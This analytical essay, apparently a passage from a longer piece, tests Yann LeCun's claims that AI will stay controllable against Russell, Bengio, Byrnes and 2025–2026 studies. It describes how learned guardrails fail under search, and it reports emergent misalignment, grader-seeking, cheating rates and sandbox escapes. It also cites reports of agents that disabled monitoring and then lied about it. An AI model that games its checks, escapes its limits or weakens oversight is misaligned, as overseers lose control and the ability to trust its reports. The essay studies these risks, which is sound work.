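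LeCun admitted that the control of corporations and governments occasionally fails, and called this "a considerably more immediate existential threat than AI". That is hard to reconcile with his claim about explicit design, because nobody designs such failures. Russell made a similar point about climate change, which he said many regard as an existential or near-existential threat. People created corporations to make a profit, not to endanger humanity, yet fossil-fuel companies foresaw global warming decades ago and campaigned successfully to keep burning carbon. Climate change may well not threaten extinction, but the example shows that the legal controls LeCun relies on can fail for decades against a capable opponent.

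LeCun argued that if the safeguards failed, a superintelligent machine would still be vulnerable to physical attack, just as a virus can kill a far more intelligent human. He added that people could build a second machine solely to neutralise the first. He claimed that the second machine would win every time if it had similar computing resources, because specialised machines always beat general ones. He compared such machines to a police force with jurisdiction only over AI. He offered no evidence that specialised machines always win, and the claim is doubtful as a general law. Bengio, summarising what he took to be Russell's view, noted that the defenders could be misaligned too and would already have weapons.

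The most useful exchange was about Facebook, LeCun's own employer. Russell had given maximising clicks on social media as an example of a machine having the wrong objective. LeCun replied that Facebook had stopped maximising clicks several years earlier, and had stopped using time spent in the app as a criterion about two years earlier. Russell said this proved his point, since Facebook stopped because the objective was wrong. He argued that the platform was not very clever but was very powerful, because it reached billions of people for hours every day. LeCun found the story unremarkable, since bad side effects had emerged and the company had taken measures against them.

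Facebook's engineers were not stupid, yet they gave a very powerful system an objective that the company later had to abandon, which counts against LeCun's first claim. But the company did change the objective, which supports his claim that people can correct mistakes. The case is weaker evidence about a future agent, because a ranking algorithm cannot oppose an edit. Philosophers disagree about whether a rational agent would want to protect its present goals, but if it did, changing its objective could be as hard as switching off the coffee robot.

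By the end of the thread, LeCun had listed what he thought both sides accepted. He wrote that nobody can predict all the consequences of a fixed set of incentives, so people must be able to update objectives and must do so when bad effects emerge. There should also be an easy way to train minor aspects of an objective through interaction, as parents do with children. He thought the two sides disagreed about the risk of inadvertently building a system that was powerful enough to be an existential threat and had a bad objective nobody could modify. Bengio wrote that as systems become more powerful, they can more easily exploit a flaw in their objective and do more damage, and he worried that this would leave people little time to react.

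Two other participants questioned how easy the safeguards would be to write. Francesca Rossi, an AI researcher at IBM, agreed with LeCun that it would be odd to build a coffee robot capable of killing without giving it priorities that ruled this out. But she said aligning machines with human values was a research challenge and "not easy". Richard Mallah, who works on AI safety, thought that there were too many caveats to write them all into an objective, and that companies had strong incentives to sell AI before it was safe enough.

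### A planner with guardrails

In *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, LeCun (2022) later sketched the kind of machine he had in mind, an agent that uses a world model to predict the results of its actions. Meta's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* illustrates the idea with a teenage driver who has never driven on snow but knows that it is slippery. In *Objective-Driven AI*, a Harvard lecture, LeCun (2024) presented the approach as a way to build systems that reason and plan "yet are steerable and safe".

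The slides of an earlier talk by LeCun (2023) show how such a system would choose what to do:

1. A perception module forms an abstract representation of the current state of the world.
2. The world model predicts the states that would follow from an imagined sequence of actions.
3. A task objective measures how far the predicted result is from the goal. A guardrail objective, made up of "immutable" terms, adds a cost for anything unsafe in any of the predicted states.
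4. The system searches for the sequence of actions with the lowest total cost and carries it out.

In symbols, the system picks the actions that minimise

task cost of the predicted result + sum of the guardrail costs of all predicted states.

LeCun notes that this is identical to model predictive control, an established method in control engineering. The new part would be learning a world model good enough for ordinary life.

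Suppose a warehouse robot has to take a box to a loading bay. Plan A goes straight through a group of workers, and plan B goes around them. Plan A is quicker, so its task cost is 1, but its true guardrail cost is 5. Plan B has a task cost of 3 and a guardrail cost of 0. Now suppose the robot relies on a learned guardrail, a neural network trained on examples to estimate danger, and this network wrongly gives plan A a guardrail cost of 1.

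| Plan | Task cost | True guardrail cost | Total with true guardrail | Learned guardrail cost | Total with learned guardrail |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A, through the workers | 1 | 5 | 6 | 1 | 2 |
| B, around the workers | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 3 |

The robot goes around the workers with the true guardrail, because 3 is less than 6, but goes through them with the learned guardrail, because 2 is less than 3. It switches to plan A as soon as the guardrail's estimate for that plan falls below 2. An error in the world model could have the same effect. If the model wrongly predicts that the workers will step aside, even a perfect guardrail will detect no danger, because it evaluates only the predicted future.

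LeCun has since claimed a stronger guarantee. The blog post *AI Development As Acceleration Stresses Institutional Wisdom* (2026) quotes his reply to Bengio's proposal that advanced AI should predict the world instead of pursuing goals. LeCun recommended the opposite, systems that can do nothing except fulfil the goals people give them. He said such a system must also, "by construction", abide by its safety guardrails.

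Adding up costs does not guarantee this. If a closed corridor raised the task cost of plan B to 7, the robot would choose plan A even with the true guardrail, because plan A's total cost would be only 6. To enforce the "must" in LeCun's reply, engineers could set a hard limit, such as rejecting every plan with a guardrail cost above 2. The robot would then reject plan A at its true cost of 5, however long the detour, but would still accept it at the learned score of 1. The system obeys the guardrail's score by construction, but this protects people only to the extent that the score is right.

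Search makes errors of this kind more likely to matter. Imagine many plans with the same true scores as plan A, and a learned guardrail that badly underestimates the danger of 1 in 100 of them. If the robot considers one such plan, the chance of finding an error is 1%. If it considers 100, the chance is 63%, and with 1,000 it is over 99.99%, assuming the errors are independent. The robot will then choose a wrongly scored plan over a safe one, because the error makes it look better. A better planner considers more plans, so improving the planner can make an imperfect guardrail less safe.

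Bengio had raised a version of this problem in 2019. LeCun suggested at the time that if people could build an AI clever enough to foil their attempts to set its objective, they could also build an equally powerful AI to set that objective. He compared the second AI to the discriminator in a generative adversarial network, which learns to tell real images, for instance, from those made by another network, the generator. Bengio answered that learned judges of this kind tend to be biased. If engineers optimise the generator against a discriminator that no longer changes, the generator ends up making a single kind of output that scores well, unless they also reward variety. He said that, for similar reasons, engineers who train agents with a learned critic use its estimates to reduce noise in training, not as the objective.

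Bengio's warning about a judge that no longer changes applies directly to a learned guardrail that stays fixed. It applies much less to guardrails that engineers write by hand using things a sensor can measure, such as a robot's speed near a person. Engineers could plausibly write such rules for a warehouse robot, but it is much harder to see how they would write one for "do not deceive anyone" or "do not make yourself impossible to switch off".

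Bengio was not alarmed. He called this a research challenge and liked Russell's alternative, a machine that is uncertain about what people want. Such a machine would avoid actions that might hurt people and leave alone the parts of the world whose value to them is unclear.

### What would go into the guardrails?

LeCun's 2022 paper only briefly discusses the fixed part of the agent's objective, which he calls the intrinsic cost. This is a single number that measures the agent's "discomfort". Designers could make it high when a robot is damaged or low on power, and low when the robot experiences something new, receives praise from humans or perceives joy in people nearby. A second module, the critic, learns to predict the future intrinsic cost.

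Steven Byrnes, who works full-time on how to give brain-like AI safe motives, argued that several of the drives work against human control (*LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, 2023). An agent that wants a full battery has a reason to make sure nobody can refuse to recharge it. It might sweet-talk people into helping, or move to a place where it can recharge without permission. An agent driven by curiosity has a similar reason to secure its own supply of new experiences. Designers could leave out hunger and pain, but Byrnes thinks a capable agent may need curiosity to learn. He also expects useful goals, such as designing a better solar cell, to create the same incentives.

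Byrnes worries more about the drives meant to make the agent kind. LeCun did not explain how to build them, so Byrnes guessed. He imagined paying people to watch video from a robot's cameras and answer questions on a scale of 1 to 10, such as whether nearby humans are joyful, in pain or praising the robot. Engineers would combine the answers into a single score, train a network to predict it and freeze that network inside the intrinsic cost.

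Byrnes then described a robot that straps people into beds and keeps them on morphine and heroin drips until they are so delirious that they thank it repeatedly. The network might well give this scene the highest scores for company, joy and praise, and a score of zero for pain. Byrnes argued that nothing in the design gives a strong reason to think the robot wouldn't do this, though he did not claim that it necessarily would.

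He attributed the problem to two learned parts that must work in situations unlike their training examples. The frozen network has to evaluate scenes no human has labelled, and the critic has to evaluate plans nobody has tried. The agent's search for high scores can find errors in both. It might, for example, find that videos with certain strange textures score extremely high, and try to make and watch them for ever. If people then wanted to switch the videos off, the agent would have a reason to stop them.

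A reader objected that the cost module would receive the world model's internal representations rather than raw video. Byrnes accepted that this might ease one of the two problems. But he thought the labelling could become much harder, because people would have to judge representations they don't understand. Those representations would also keep changing as the world model learned, while the cost module stayed the same. Another reply, *H-JEPA might be technically alignable in a modified form*, proposes changes to LeCun's architecture that might meet Byrnes's objections.

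The 2022 paper also complicates LeCun's 2019 argument that machines would be easy to control because engineers could modify their objectives directly. In the paper, he wrote that the intrinsic cost must be "immutable and not subject to learning (nor to external modifications)", to stop the agent from drifting into bad behaviour. One commenter on Byrnes's post sensibly suggested reconciling the two by keeping the cost fixed in each version of a system and revising it slowly between versions. But a fault that appears after release would then remain until the developers replaced every copy, so adding a new term would no longer be the quick fix LeCun described to Russell.

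Byrnes's example does not prove that LeCun's design would be dangerous, since LeCun might have better terms in mind. Byrnes thinks a solution probably exists, because human brains run on something similar and people are sometimes kind, but he wants researchers to find it before they build the rest of the system. The possibility of a solution is not enough for LeCun's argument, because an engineer's freedom to choose the objective is a safeguard only if the engineer knows which objective to choose. Nobody has yet specified that objective for an agent as capable as the one LeCun describes.

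### Aims that developers have to discover

Language models have no cost module of this kind. Their developers choose the training data and the rewards, and training adjusts billions of numerical weights until the outputs score well. The developers don't write the model's aims into those weights, so they have to test the model after training to learn what its aims are.

LeCun regards this as a defect. In a Paris talk transcribed in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*, he called for systems that are controllable and safe "by design" rather than through fine-tuning, the extra training that adapts a finished language model. So he could fairly cite a language model's failure as a reason to prefer his own architecture, and the failure does not refute his proposal. It is still relevant to whether designers choose the objectives of the AI systems that companies have built.

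One test of this argument is a July 2026 experiment with made-up documents, reported in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026). A model whose goal is to help the user and a model whose goal is a high score behave identically whenever the grader rewards helpful answers, so the experiment had to make the two goals conflict. Later versions of OpenAI's o3 acted more in line with what their grader rewarded than earlier versions did.

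They trained two copies of the same model on documents that set the grader against another authority, such as OpenAI's leadership, over a style of code. The second copy's documents swapped the two preferences. Højmark and colleagues then gave both copies ordinary programming tasks and computed

grader gap = rate of a style when the grader prefers it − rate of the same style when the grader prefers the opposite.

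A large positive gap means the model follows the grader even against the other authority. They measured the gap on 14 programming tests for four versions of o3, all from a training run without safety training. The gap's rise during training was specific to the grader. It changed comparatively little when the documents set two other authorities against each other, such as users against OpenAI's leadership.

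They also tested honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain file-editing tool, although it needed the tool to finish its task. The longer account, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, gives these rates of broken promises:

| Version of o3 | Documents describe a grader that rewards finishing the task | Documents describe a grader that rewards honesty | Difference |
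| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

In each case the documents described OpenAI's leadership as wanting the opposite of what the grader rewarded. The late version therefore mostly broke its promise when the documents described leaders who demanded honesty, and mostly kept it when they described leaders who wanted the task finished at all costs. A second test, in which the model could falsify regulatory reports, showed the same pattern.

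To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three models, each to please a known authority. On short programming tasks, the method identified the right authority each time, but on three other tests it pointed slightly more to the grader than to users for the model trained to please users. They also tested two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained to cheat on programming tests. After that training, the average grader gap for a particular coding style rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in one model, but only from 2 to 15 in the other.

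The o3 result comes from a single training run and mostly short tasks. The versions tested had no safety training, so they are weak evidence of how the released o3 would behave. The effect also did not appear when the experiment was repeated with Olmo 3. Still, o3's developers chose the rewards, and training produced a sensitivity to the grader that they had not specified and needed an elaborate experiment to measure. They were far from being able to read the model's objective and edit it.

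A related problem arises in LeCun's architecture. Pursuing its score is a failure in a language model, but LeCun's planner is designed to minimise its cost function. Its designers would not have to ask whether it was really doing so, but any difference between that function and what they wanted would directly affect its plans.

### Misbehaviour outside the training task

The second group of experiments began by accident. Jan Betley and colleagues at the nonprofit Truthful AI fine-tuned GPT-4o and other models on about 6,000 requests for code, each answered with code that had a security flaw. According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025), nothing in the data marked the code as insecure. The models learned to write insecure code, as expected, but some also said that AI should enslave humans, praised the Nazis or suggested murdering a husband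 with antifreeze. Betley's team called this emergent misalignment. GPT-4o gave clearly misaligned answers 20% of the time on selected questions and 5.9% on a larger set. Without the fine-tuning, it almost never did.

*Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes two controls that Betley's team ran. Models trained on secure code did not become broadly misaligned. Other models were trained on the same insecure code, but with the user asking for it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a class. They did not become broadly misaligned on the standard questions either. So the insecure code alone did not explain the effect. Betley's team suspected that it mattered whether the answers implied bad intentions.

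Dubiński and colleagues tested several corrections, which is relevant to LeCun's claim that people can correct bad behaviour when it surfaces. In one experiment, they mixed the insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations. When a fifth of the training data was insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to the usual questions less than 0.4% of the time. But when they asked it to put its answers into a Python code template, which resembled the insecure training examples, the rate was 22.3%.

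They found the same thing when they trained GPT-4o on recipes. A fifth of the recipes were for poisonous fish dishes, and the rest were harmless and contained no fish. The model gave no misaligned answers when a user was bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the user was bored on a fishing trip.

Further training on 10,000 examples of good behaviour worked better. Afterwards, a model that had first trained only on insecure code gave misaligned answers 0.41% of the time, even with the code template. LeCun is right that developers can reduce bad behaviour once they know about it. It is harder to know whether the behaviour has gone, because a model can pass the standard test and still misbehave when a prompt resembles the original data.

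Some researchers doubt that such experiments reveal much about how companies train their models. *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (2026) reports an objection by Minder and colleagues, who argue that training on narrow data is an unrealistic stand-in for full training and that experimenters should mix in harmless data. Dubiński and colleagues did mix in harmless data, and the problem still appeared, but only under certain conditions. However, they deliberately included far more bad examples than a careful company would. Their results show what can happen when bad data gets into training, but not how often it does.

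In August 2026, Li, Dai and colleagues showed in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* that emergent misalignment is fairly predictable. Before any harmful fine-tuning, they measured how far each of 822 test prompts was from the centre of the fine-tuning data in the model's internal representations. They then fine-tuned the models and scored how evil the answers were. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, prompts closer to the data drew more evil answers. The average rank correlation between distance and evil score was −0.73, where −1 is a perfect inverse relation. Without the fine-tuning, it was −0.07.

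This gives designers back some control, because they could look for the most vulnerable prompts before training. But Li and colleagues averaged the scores over groups of up to 20 similar prompts and reported results from the layer of each network with the highest correlation, so predictions for individual prompts would probably be less accurate. A developer would also have to know which part of the data was harmful.

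The latest large test confirms that the effect appears across many questions and models. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (November 2026), Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues fine-tuned eight open models on 13 datasets and tested them on 3,202 items covering eight kinds of bad behaviour, including deception and hostility to humans. They left out test items from the same subject area as the training data. For 12 of the datasets, they also trained control models on the same prompts with good answers, and these showed almost no increase in bad behaviour. Models with nearly the same overall rate of misalignment could misbehave in very different ways, so a developer who checks only the overall rate may not know what needs correcting. Domingues and colleagues trained each model only once on each dataset, and they note that researchers still disagree about why narrow training has such broad effects.

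Nobody designed these models to be hostile to people, which weakens LeCun's claim that dangerous machines have to be explicitly designed. It does not refute the claim, because the models mostly produced nasty text and had no means of threatening humanity.

The experiments are relevant to his architecture only where it relies on learned parts. Engineers would have to train a guardrail network on examples of some kinds of harm and would want it to recognise every other kind too. Li and colleagues found that the effects of narrow training fade with distance from the training data. If a learned guardrail behaves the same way, it will be least reliable for the plans least like its examples, and a superintelligent planner is likely to produce many such plans.

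## The argument that no existing system shows warning signs

LeCun has argued since 2019 that existing AI is too limited to justify a debate about extinction, though his conditions for starting one have varied. In the Facebook thread he asked for at least "a hint of a beginning of a design" for an autonomous machine of non-trivial intelligence, a remark that opens The Next Web's *Why Facebook's AI guru isn't scared of killer robots* (2019). Business Insider's *You're wrongly conditioned by sci-fi to believe robots want to kill humans* (2023) reports that he told the Financial Times in October 2023 that the debate was "very premature" until somebody had a design that could rival a cat at learning. According to 박's *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박* (2026), published by the South Korean site iNews24, he told an audience in Seoul on 12 October 2026 that current AI is not smart enough to control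 humanity.

Hinton and Bengio could accept the Seoul remark, because they fear systems more capable than today's. The remark would also be a poor test of when to start worrying, since a machine that met it could already control humanity. They need to show that existing systems have *warning signs*, meaning capabilities or behaviours that would make a later loss of control more likely, even if the systems that have them don't threaten anyone's survival.

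### Nothing exists yet, or nothing can be learned yet

Critics who call the worry premature may mean that nothing relevant exists yet, or that nobody can usefully study the danger until something does. The first claim is empirical and may be true one year and false the next, while the second depends on what a science of the risk would need.

LeCun's comparison with turbojets in 1930, which Fortune (2023) also reported, concerns whether safety can be studied before a technology exists. The date weakens the comparison, because Frank Whittle applied for a patent on a turbojet in January 1930 and first ran one in 1937. During those seven years, some safety questions could be studied from the design, while others required a working engine.

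How much we can learn about later AI systems from present ones depends on how similar they will be. LeCun expects little resemblance. In TIME's interview *Yann LeCun*, he said that large language models are an "off-ramp" from the highway to truly intelligent machines. If he is right, a language model's behavior, good or bad, is poor evidence about those machines. In Seoul he pointed out that developers can fine-tune language models not to give dangerous answers. This is some reassurance about today's chatbots but, on his own view, hardly any about later systems.

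He also doesn't seem to believe that study must wait. In the TIME interview he said that engineers had not begun to solve the safety problem because they had no good design for a superintelligent system. He then described hard-wired guardrails, which he had thought about for years and believes would make such a system safe. If he can reason usefully about a machine that nobody has built, Russell can too.

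A better case for waiting is that attention is scarce. The Next Web quoted Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis, who compared the worry to fretting about traffic accidents in the fourteenth century, when better hygiene would have helped people more. In 2019 that was a reasonable view of priorities. But waiting depends on someone noticing when to stop, and knowing what to look for takes research.

### Ng asks a chatbot to kill everyone

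Shortly after the Senate forum, Ng looked for warning signs himself. Thubron's *Google Brain co-founder tests AI doomsday threat* describes how Ng tried to get GPT-4 to kill everyone. He first asked about a function to trigger global thermonuclear war. He then asked GPT-4 to reduce carbon emissions and added that humans are the biggest cause of them, to see whether it would propose wiping people out. It suggested a publicity campaign about climate change. Variations on the prompts also failed, and Ng concluded that existing systems were "quite safe". He thought the odds of an AI accidentally wiping out humanity because of a badly worded request were vanishingly small.

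The emissions prompt fairly tested one simple scenario, in which a machine takes any goal literally and pursues it in the most destructive way. GPT-4 evidently understood what people want well enough to avoid that. But both camps expected a 2023 chatbot to refuse, so the refusal was weak evidence for either side.

The chatbot's refusal was weak evidence of safety, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose you think there is a 10% chance that far more capable systems will be dangerous, and that a 2023 chatbot would refuse Ng 98% of the time if that is true and 99.9% of the time if it is false. By Bayes' rule, a refusal should lower your estimate to about 9.8%. The test was still worth running, because a chatbot that went along with the plan would have raised the estimate to about 69%.

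A handful of prompts can't measure a low rate of failure either. If a model gives twenty harmless answers out of twenty, its failure rate could still be as high as 14%, at the usual 95% confidence level. GPT-4 also had no means of killing anyone, so Ng was testing what it would write. The agents of 2026 can act on other people's computers, and developers have had to study how their agents behave there.

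### Proofs, programs and the cat

In 2023 LeCun told the Financial Times that AI models did not understand how the world works and were incapable of planning or real reasoning. In Seoul he said that current AI only reproduces knowledge people have already accumulated, except in mathematics and software development.

These are big exceptions. AI systems have produced new mathematical proofs that a computer can check step by step. People can accept such a proof as new knowledge without deciding whether the model really understands numbers.

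Agents now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) cites a March 2025 estimate that the length of task AI systems can carry out on their own was doubling every seven months. At that rate it would have grown about sevenfold by November 2026.

The mathematical results are only an indirect warning sign. They show that a model can arrive at something its training data did not contain, but a new theorem doesn't endanger anyone. Programming skill is a much more direct concern, because an agent acts on the world through computers. The better it programs, the more it can do without help, and the longer the task, the more it does before a person looks at the result. Programming is therefore an awkward exception for LeCun to make, since an agent would need that skill to get around the limits people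 set for it.

LeCun discounts all this because language models have a weak grasp of physical reality. A cat learns to judge jumps by watching and trying, and can then jump onto a shelf it has never seen. He wants robots that can likewise predict what will happen next and do things they have not trained for. Success in mathematics does not refute his comparison, which is about how a system learns, because language models learn from vastly more text than any person could read. His point also bears on extinction, because an AI would have to act in the physical world to kill everyone.

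Matching a cat is a strange test for when to worry, though. An agent that fails it can still break into a company's servers, and cats pass it without being a threat to people. How dangerous a system is depends on what it can do, however inefficiently it learned to do it. LeCun also named no way to measure whether a machine had matched a cat, so people could disagree for years about whether it had happened.

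### What went wrong with talking apes

No automatic check exists for whether a machine is deceiving people or trying to escape their control. Summerfield and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, think researchers have often judged this badly. They looked at studies of "scheming", in which an AI system covertly and strategically pursues misaligned goals, and found the same mistakes that had ruined an earlier field.

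In the 1960s Allen and Beatrix Gardner began to teach sign language to a chimpanzee called Washoe. She learned 132 signs, and signed "water bird" when she first saw a swan. Francine Patterson reported that her gorilla Koko knew more than 1,000 signs. By 1978 many researchers believed that apes were about to master language. But the people who interpreted the signs had raised the animals themselves, and they wrote down the most impressive moments without asking how often similar moments would happen by chance.

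Herb Terrace, a psychologist at Columbia University, had hoped that his chimpanzee, Nim Chimpsky, would one day interpret for wild chimpanzees. After recording every session and tallying the results, he found that the trainers had been prompting Nim without realising it. Nim's longest "sentence" had 16 signs and amounted to repeatedly asking for an orange. The data fitted a simpler explanation, that apes make signs more or less at random until they get a treat. The funding disappeared after Terrace published his findings.

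Summerfield and colleagues found a similar reliance on anecdote in AI research. In one famous story, GPT-4 hired a worker through TaskRabbit and pretended to be blind so that the worker would solve a test meant to keep out bots. Few people who repeat the story mention that a researcher had suggested TaskRabbit and did the browsing, which GPT-4 couldn't do.

They also complain that many studies lack a proper comparison. In one report on chess, o3 tried to rewrite the board in 74% of games. They accept this as hacking, but they object that the report's definition of a hack also covered unexpected moves, which may just be bad ones. In a study of whether models deliberately hide their abilities, the experimenters had told the models to give wrong answers, so the result might show only that models follow instructions.

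Their most useful example compares two experiments. Suppose a researcher tells a model both to finish a set of problems and to shut itself down, and it sometimes keeps working. That sounds like resistance to shutdown. Suppose the researcher then tells it to recommend one dessert but also mentions that another is better, and it wavers between them. The two experiments have the same structure, but nobody would cite the second as evidence of a threat to humanity. Researchers need to run both to find out whether the model treats shutdown differently from other conflicting instructions.

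LeCun could use much of this, and so could Mitchell in her dispute with Hinton about self-preservation. But Summerfield and colleagues write that they want better methods because they take the risks seriously, and they do not say that scheming is impossible or even unlikely in future models. They argue that the evidence of 2025 was poor, but the remedies they recommend assume that researchers can already study the danger. A sound study would compare the worrying condition with one that differs in a single respect, measure how often the behaviour occurs, and state its hypothesis before collecting the data.

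"Lessons from a Chimp" separates a model's *capability*, what it is able to do, from its *propensity*, what it tends to do when nobody tells it to. To the objection that we should act on anecdotes if the worst case is terrible, the paper replies that the size of a danger should not change how we read the evidence for it. That seems right, although it leaves open how much evidence we should need before taking precautions. The paper concedes that its comparison with research on ape language fails in one respect, because AI models improve every few months and chimpanzees did not.

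### How often agents cheat

The best-measured behaviour is cheating, which researchers call *reward hacking*. An agent cheats when it takes a shortcut that passes the checks on its work but doesn't do the job properly. On 1 December 2026 the security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which publishes results from its safety tests, including the cheating rates of 20 models. Faisal (2026) explains in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* that each model faces 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five repeats of every variant. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in shared file storage. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting it.

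The table combines rates from the tracker with those in InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

| Model | Developer | Runs in which the agent cheated |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
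| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

These base rates give both sides some support. LeCun thinks bad behaviour is a matter of engineering, and a gap this wide suggests that developers can do a great deal about it. But every model in the table cheated at least occasionally on ordinary work, and a company that runs a million tasks with the best model should expect cheating on thousands of them if its tasks resemble Gray Swan's.

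It is less clear what cheating on small tasks implies about large ones. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) quotes in its headline the view that such cheating signals worse trouble where the stakes are higher. InternetUA mentions some evidence for this, an Anthropic study from August in which models that had learned to cheat during training went on to more serious misbehaviour. But deleting a colleague's file is far less serious than seizing power, and Gray Swan's rates alone don't show whether one leads to the other.

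In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) tested whether AI agents stop cheating when told not to. The study ran 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks under three sets of instructions, and Kouremetis audited each of the 1,518 runs. With the ordinary instructions, 37.1% of the passes involved cheating. The strictest instructions listed forbidden behaviours and warned that cheating meant automatic failure. Kouremetis reports that the tendency to cheat fell from 33.0% to 8.5% under these instructions, but eight models still passed tasks by cheating, and four showed signs of cheating more.

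A clear prohibition removed about three quarters of the cheating, and that portion seems to have come from a misunderstanding of the rules. The rest does not, but it may not be defiance either. A model told both to solve a problem and to solve it honestly can't follow both instructions when it can't find an honest solution.

The measured rate of cheating also depends heavily on who is counting and how. NIST, the US standards agency, had earlier searched for models that solved tasks from Cybench, a set of 40 security challenges, by finding the answers online. It identified three cases for GPT-5, one for o3 and none for the other models. Kouremetis gives the NIST figure as 0.3% of logs. His own figure of 37.1% is a share of successful runs only. Models passed 41.5% of the time, so it equals about 15% of all runs, which is still about 50 times the NIST figure. Different models, tasks and definitions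 probably explain much of the gap, so neither figure should be treated as the general rate at which AI cheats.

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) comes closest to the kind of study Summerfield and colleagues asked for. Vaid preregistered 17 experiments and ran them on 20,111 agents built from six leading models. The agents worked in teams and could see a shared record of their teammates' submissions. When Vaid told them that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, when the record was still empty. Among agents that saw that a teammate's cheating submission had been accepted, 94% cheated.

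Vaid then gave agents a new problem and an empty record. Of those that had earlier seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had earlier seen an empty record. Everything else was the same, so exposure to the cheat must have caused the difference. In other experiments Vaid changed only the label on the cheat, and most agents copied the cheat even when it was labeled as rejected.

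This is good evidence about what makes cheating spread. It doesn't settle whether cheating is misalignment, because an agent told that passing the tests is enough might reasonably think that is the job. LeCun explained the more dramatic events of the summer in much the same way.

### LeCun and the leaky sandboxes

In mid-July 2026, OpenAI was testing whether several of its models could find and exploit flaws in software. According to Furze's *Rogue AI* (2026), the company had relaxed some of its usual safeguards to learn what the models could do, and relied on an isolated environment to keep them off the open internet. The isolation failed, and the models broke into Hugging Face. InternetUA reports that they were looking for answers to the test. OpenAI called the incident the first known autonomous cyberattack by an AI, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own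 monitoring* (2026).

There were other cases. Furze writes that within a fortnight three large AI companies admitted that their models had broken into other people's systems. In August, Stokel-Walker reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests* that agents had taken unauthorised actions online during a British safety evaluation. In July, the UK AI Security Institute had tested five leading models for cheating on cybersecurity tasks. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five cheated and most would not admit it when asked.

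Constantin reported in October that LeCun said the agents were "doing exactly what they've been asked to do" and that the sandboxes meant to hold them were "leaky and horribly designed". He blamed poor human oversight and system design, called the incidents "totally preventable", and said that many AI labs lack a basic grasp of cybersecurity.

He is right about the sandbox, and OpenAI also says that the isolation failed. The incidents may well have been preventable too. But the agents could still have been misaligned, because a faulty sandbox explains how they were able to get out but doesn't explain why they tried.

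LeCun's remaining claim is that the agents did "exactly what they've been asked to do." OpenAI had asked them to attack software, so his explanation fits this incident better than any of the others. But nobody had asked them to attack Hugging Face. Their goal was a good result on the test, and they pursued it in a way that OpenAI did not want. LeCun is mistaken if he means that the agents did what OpenAI intended. If his phrase also covers pursuing a goal in a way nobody wanted, it is close to a definition of misalignment, and it describes Russell's coffee robot too.

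Other critics of talk about rogue machines have drawn less reassuring conclusions from the same events. Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"* (2026) calls the word an unhelpful anthropomorphism that obscures important issues. Furze agrees that none of the cases involved a rogue AI, and writes that this "is exactly why it should worry you". Marcus, who has long doubted that language models are very intelligent, wrote in October that the current generation of agents "simply cannot be trusted". LeCun asked in 2019 why anybody would be so stupid as to build a car without brakes, and Marcus's *We must recall open-ended AI agents with internet access from the market* (2026) compares these agents to cars with defective brakes.

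Two cases that OpenAI reported in October are harder for LeCun to explain, because neither involved a leaky sandbox or a request for an attack. An agent doing a repair switched off automatic alerts to the security team, treating an earlier instruction not to send messages during a search as a reason to disable them. Another agent removed the monitoring from a program it was moving, to match a reference version, and then falsely told the user that it had not. ABC News reports that both agents had considered whether to keep the safeguards and took routine instructions as permission to weaken them.

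OpenAI said that this might be "benign" over-persistence, but that it did not yet have a "satisfying explanation". This makes LeCun's confidence look premature. OpenAI built the agents and could examine its own records, yet it could not say why they did it, and LeCun had not seen those records when he spoke about the earlier incidents. The lack of an explanation is not evidence of hidden motives, since many harmless software faults also go unexplained.

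### How to tell carelessness from misalignment

Collecting more incidents won't settle whether existing systems show warning signs. *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, from Reward Hacking in the Wild, lists 3,607 user reports of agents misbehaving, and rates about 41% of them as negligible and 3.4% as severe. Nobody has verified the reports or knows how many tasks went well, which matters because the same number of reports would be alarming if it came from 10,000 tasks but trivial if it came from a billion.

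Reading the reasoning a model writes before it acts helps only a little. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), from MIRI, an institute that has long warned about AI, says that agents sometimes ignore an instruction not to cheat even while mentioning it in their reasoning, which counts against LeCun. But it also cites Kunvar Thaman's finding that 72% of cheating episodes came with an explicit rationale. This suggests that models often present the shortcut as legitimate problem-solving, which is closer to LeCun's view. Summerfield and colleagues warn that this written reasoning may only partly reflect how the model reached its answer.

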